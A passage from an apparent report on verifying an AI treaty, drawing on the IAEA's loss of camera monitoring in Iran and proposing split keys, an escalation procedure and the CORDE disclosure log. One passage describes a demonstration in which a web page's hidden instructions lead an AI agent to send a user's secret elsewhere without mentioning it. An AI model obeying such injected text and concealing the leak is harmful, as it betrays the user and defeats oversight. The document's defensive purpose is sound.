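The cameras were part of the 2015 nuclear deal, which gave the agency more access than Iran's basic safeguards agreement. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped observing it. In February 2021, under a new law, Iran announced an end to the extra monitoring. Two days before the cutoff, it reached a temporary understanding that let the agency continue its necessary monitoring for up to three months, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), one of a series of reports with that title.

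The equipment kept running, and the data stayed in Iran under seal. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure* reports that the agency would get the data only if the parties restored the 2015 deal. Iran's acting envoy to the agency publicly set the same condition, according to Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data*.

When the three months ran out on 24 May 2021, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, Ali Akbar Salehi, agreed with Grossi that storage and recording would continue for another month. But four days later, Iran wrote that it had decided not to extend the understanding, though it would keep the recordings for up to a month. That implied a threat, because Iran could erase them when the month ended. Grossi answered that without the complete data the agency could not re-establish "continuity of knowledge", its term for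 an unbroken account of nuclear equipment and material.

The extra month ended on 24 June. The following day, the IAEA reported that Iran had not answered a letter asking what would happen next. Afterwards, the agency had only informal indications that its cameras were still recording.

By then the agency had probably lost some footage. On 23 June, an incident that Iran called sabotage occurred at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran removed the agency's four cameras and, on 4 September, showed them to inspectors. One was destroyed, one was badly damaged and two looked intact. Inspectors sealed the storage media from three cameras without examining them. The IAEA reported that month that the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing.

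An unnamed Iranian official said the attack had also destroyed the storage device, according to Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*. Grossi doubted this and asked, "Where is it?" (Iran International's *IAEA Has Doubts That Iran Surveillance Camera's Footage Vanished*). The agency had no second copy that could show who was right.

Maintenance was another weak point. The agency's standard practice is for inspectors to service equipment at least every three months if it does not regularly send data to headquarters in Vienna. That deadline passed around 24 August. On 12 September, Iran agreed to let inspectors service the equipment and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran, sealed by both the IAEA and Iran.

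Inspectors did the work between 20 and 22 September everywhere except Karaj. Iran turned them away from the Karaj workshop on 26 September, which the IAEA called contrary to the agreed terms. Iran didn't let the agency install new cameras there until December, so nobody can be certain whether the workshop made centrifuge parts in the meantime.

The servicing continued on schedule for about six months. On 8 June 2022, Iran told the IAEA to remove the equipment. Inspectors took down 27 cameras and two other monitoring systems and left them in Iran under seal, together with the recordings. The agency estimated that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks, but it lasted much longer. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022) described the withheld footage as a pressure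 tactic to restore the deal.

By February 2023 the agency had concluded that even a full return to the deal would not fill the gap in its records. It would have to compare the sealed recordings with Iran's declarations, and it had no recordings from after June 2022. It could not rule out that Iran had made far more centrifuges than inspectors had observed. It would therefore need to establish a new baseline with a fresh count, while past production remained uncertain.

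The IAEA installed new cameras at workshops in Isfahan in May 2023, but again had no access to the footage. That September, the agency said it had seen no data from its surveillance cameras since February 2021, according to Dawn's *IAEA says Iran has slowed down pace of uranium enrichment*.

In *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA concludes that it has lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and will not be able to restore it. According to the report, the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025 hit a building at the Tehran Research Center and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan. Inspectors had sealed recordings at the Tehran center and at workshops in Isfahan three years earlier, so the attacks may have destroyed some of those recordings. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to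 let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed nuclear facilities.

### What a split key could have changed

The two seals on the storage media resembled a split key, because neither party could open the media without leaving evidence for the other. But a seal only reveals tampering and cannot stop anyone from breaking it or destroying what is inside.

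If the recordings had been encrypted under a split key, the agency and Iran could have stored several copies in neutral countries, since nobody could have read a copy without enough key shares. Encryption alone would not have stopped Iran from erasing the recordings, but with copies abroad, its threat to do so would have had no force, and the recordings would have survived the attacks. If the cameras had sent out encrypted footage every hour, the agency might have lost no more than the last hour at Karaj.

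The key rule would have determined who could open the copies. If Iran and the agency had each held one of two shares, both needed to decrypt, Iran could have withheld its share until the parties restored the deal, which is roughly what it did with the recordings. If Iran, the agency and a neutral state had each held a share, and any two were enough, the agency and the neutral state could have opened the copies without Iran. Iran would have had little reason to accept that rule in 2021, when the withheld footage was a bargaining tool. States would be more likely to agree to it at the start of a treaty, before either side knows what the records will contain.

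Hashes would have helped with a smaller problem. If the cameras had sent Vienna a hash of their footage every few minutes, the agency would have known within minutes whether they were still running, instead of relying on informal hints. It could also have confirmed later that the sealed footage was unaltered.

A split key can protect only evidence that exists, and most of what the agency lost in Iran was never recorded. Split keys could not have kept the cameras running after June 2022, recorded what happened in the Karaj workshop while it had no cameras, or revealed whether Iran was making centrifuges somewhere else. An AI host could create similar gaps by switching off its gateway or running a hidden data center.

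### A possible escalation procedure

A five-step procedure could fill in the details of Cankaya's proposal for stepwise disclosure. It would begin with the checks that reveal the least, which should resolve most false alarms. A host could reasonably object to every step.

To settle a dispute, the evaluation cluster can repeat the check on the same record with at least one change of hardware or software. The host may object that each extra run could leak data, so the treaty could allow only two repeats. The host could choose the alternative machine for one repeat, and the inspectorate could choose it for the other.

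If the failure persists, the cluster widens the sample to related records, such as other answers from the same model in the same hour. This makes a violation concentrated in those records much easier to find. If 10 percent of one hour's answers were false, about 30 random checks of that hour's answers would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Sampling at random from the whole year would take about 263,000 checks to have the same chance.

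A host may see this as a search for violations without specific grounds. Even without reading the records, the inspectorate could learn which customers or products are linked to failed checks. To limit this, the treaty could define in advance which records count as related and how many the cluster may check. The cluster could also report only the number of failures, which for 30 records would reveal at most about 5 bits of information, compared with up to 30 bits for separate verdicts.

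A wider sample may show that something is wrong without revealing the cause. Agreed experts would then need to examine error logs, software versions and perhaps the chips themselves. The host would have a serious objection, because the experts would remember what they saw, and a rival would especially want an AI hardware expert inside the facility.

The parties could agree on a list of experts, including some from neutral states, when they sign the treaty. The host could reject a few names for each investigation, but not the whole list. The experts would work inside the facility, without their own devices, and submit a report in a fixed format. In it, they would explain the cause of the mismatch but leave out the weights, the code and customers' text. Both parties could have an expert present, so neither has to rely on the other's account.

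The parties need to open a narrow part of the sealed archive if the host has lost the records or the experts suspect that it supplied false ones. If the record key changes every hour, opening one hour of records would expose 720 billion tokens in the example data center. Changing the key every minute would reduce that to 12 billion, and the extra locked keys would take up only about 50 megabytes a year.

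The host can fairly object that almost all of those tokens belong to customers uninvolved in the dispute, so the evaluation cluster should keep only the records that match the disputed hashes and erase the rest. The host may also fear that the other key holders will open more than they admit. Besides splitting the neutral share among several states, the treaty could require the other key holders to show the host each request before they act on it.

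The inspectorate should treat a host's refusal as a finding. If refusal had no consequences, a guilty host could stop an investigation when it came close to exposing a violation. But refusal does not prove guilt, because a host may have military secrets to protect or may have lost its records in an accident.

The IAEA separates these questions. On 12 June 2025, before the attacks, its governing board found that Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared material and sites were themselves non-compliance. It separately found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. Neither finding stated that Iran had diverted any. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records both findings, along with Iran's objection to inspections after the attacks. Iran wrote in February 2026 that "acts of aggression" and continuing threats had made normal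 safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

An AI treaty could use similar categories. "Unable to verify" would mean that the inspectorate lacked evidence, "failure to cooperate" would mean that the host had missed a deadline without an accepted reason, and "violation" would mean that evidence showed a breach of the rules. Before a finding of failure to cooperate, the host should have time to offer another way to answer the question, such as a replay on equipment that a neutral state supplies. Refusal could still carry a penalty, but if it were much smaller than the penalty for a proven violation, guilty hosts would refuse.

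A refusal is stronger evidence of a violation when honest hosts rarely refuse. Suppose the evidence so far makes a violation 47 percent likely, as it would after one repeat if 1 percent of false alarms had a lasting cause, and that 90 percent of guilty hosts would refuse the next step. If only 5 percent of honest hosts would refuse, a refusal raises the probability of a violation to 94 percent. If 45 percent of honest hosts would refuse because the step endangers their secrets, a refusal raises it to only 64 percent. The safeguards therefore help the inspectorate as well as the host, because they give honest hosts less reason to refuse.

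### Recording each disclosure before it happens

During an investigation, the host needs to know exactly what information leaves the protected machines. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CORDE that records this. CORDE was designed for users of commercial AI services, not for treaties, but the problem is similar.

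CORDE runs an AI model in a trusted execution environment. Before the software can send out anything derived from a user's data, it must write an entry in a log, which runs in a separate protected environment, and the log must confirm the entry. The entry contains the exact data, the recipient and a stated reason. If the log does not respond, the data stays inside the trusted execution environment.

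The log numbers each user's entries and signs the latest number. A user who receives every entry from 1 to that number knows that none is missing. Each log also has its own cryptographic key, which the user checks before sending any data. Otherwise the company could record disclosures in one log and show the user a different one.

Shiina and colleagues tested the delay on 723 tasks in which an AI agent used simulated online services. The average task took 153.66 seconds without the log and 154.34 seconds with it, an increase of 0.44 percent. The increase is small partly because the AI model took up nearly all the time. Each entry added about 43 milliseconds, which would hardly matter in a treaty investigation that released a few reports a day. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched an entry in the log.

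They also demonstrated an investigation that resembles the work of the agreed experts. A user gave an AI agent an invented secret and told it not to send the secret anywhere. The user then asked for a café's opening hours, and hidden instructions on a web page tricked the agent into sending the secret to an outside address. The agent's answer did not mention this, but the log recorded the request. A second AI agent read the saved conversation inside the protected environment, identified the web page as the cause and wrote a report that left out the secret, so the company could diagnose the failure without seeing the secret.

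This was a single demonstration with invented data, and the paper does not measure how reliably such an investigator works. CORDE also records leaks without preventing them, so in the example the secret had already leaked by the time the user read the log.

Other limits matter more between rival states. Like the Gemini pilot, the system depends on trusting the chip makers. It also assumes that the company won't hide secrets in coded entries, because the entries would remain as evidence and could damage its reputation. An intelligence service might accept that risk for a valuable set of weights. The design does not cover signals hidden in the timing of messages. If enough of the log's machines crash, the history can become unreadable, and a user cannot tell whether the crash was an accident or an attempt to hide something.

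An evaluation cluster could use the same rule without depending on one trusted chip. Before a report left the facility, each party's computers would record its contents, recipient and purpose in their own copy of the log. They would release the report only if the entries matched, and the splitters on the outgoing fiber would show whether the cluster had sent anything else. If one party lost its copy, the others would still have theirs.

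The host could also have a day to object to an entry before the report goes out, since a record made just before disclosure comes too late to protect a secret. To keep this from becoming a veto, the treaty could limit the host to requesting the removal of specific secrets and have a neutral expert inside the facility decide whether the report needs them.
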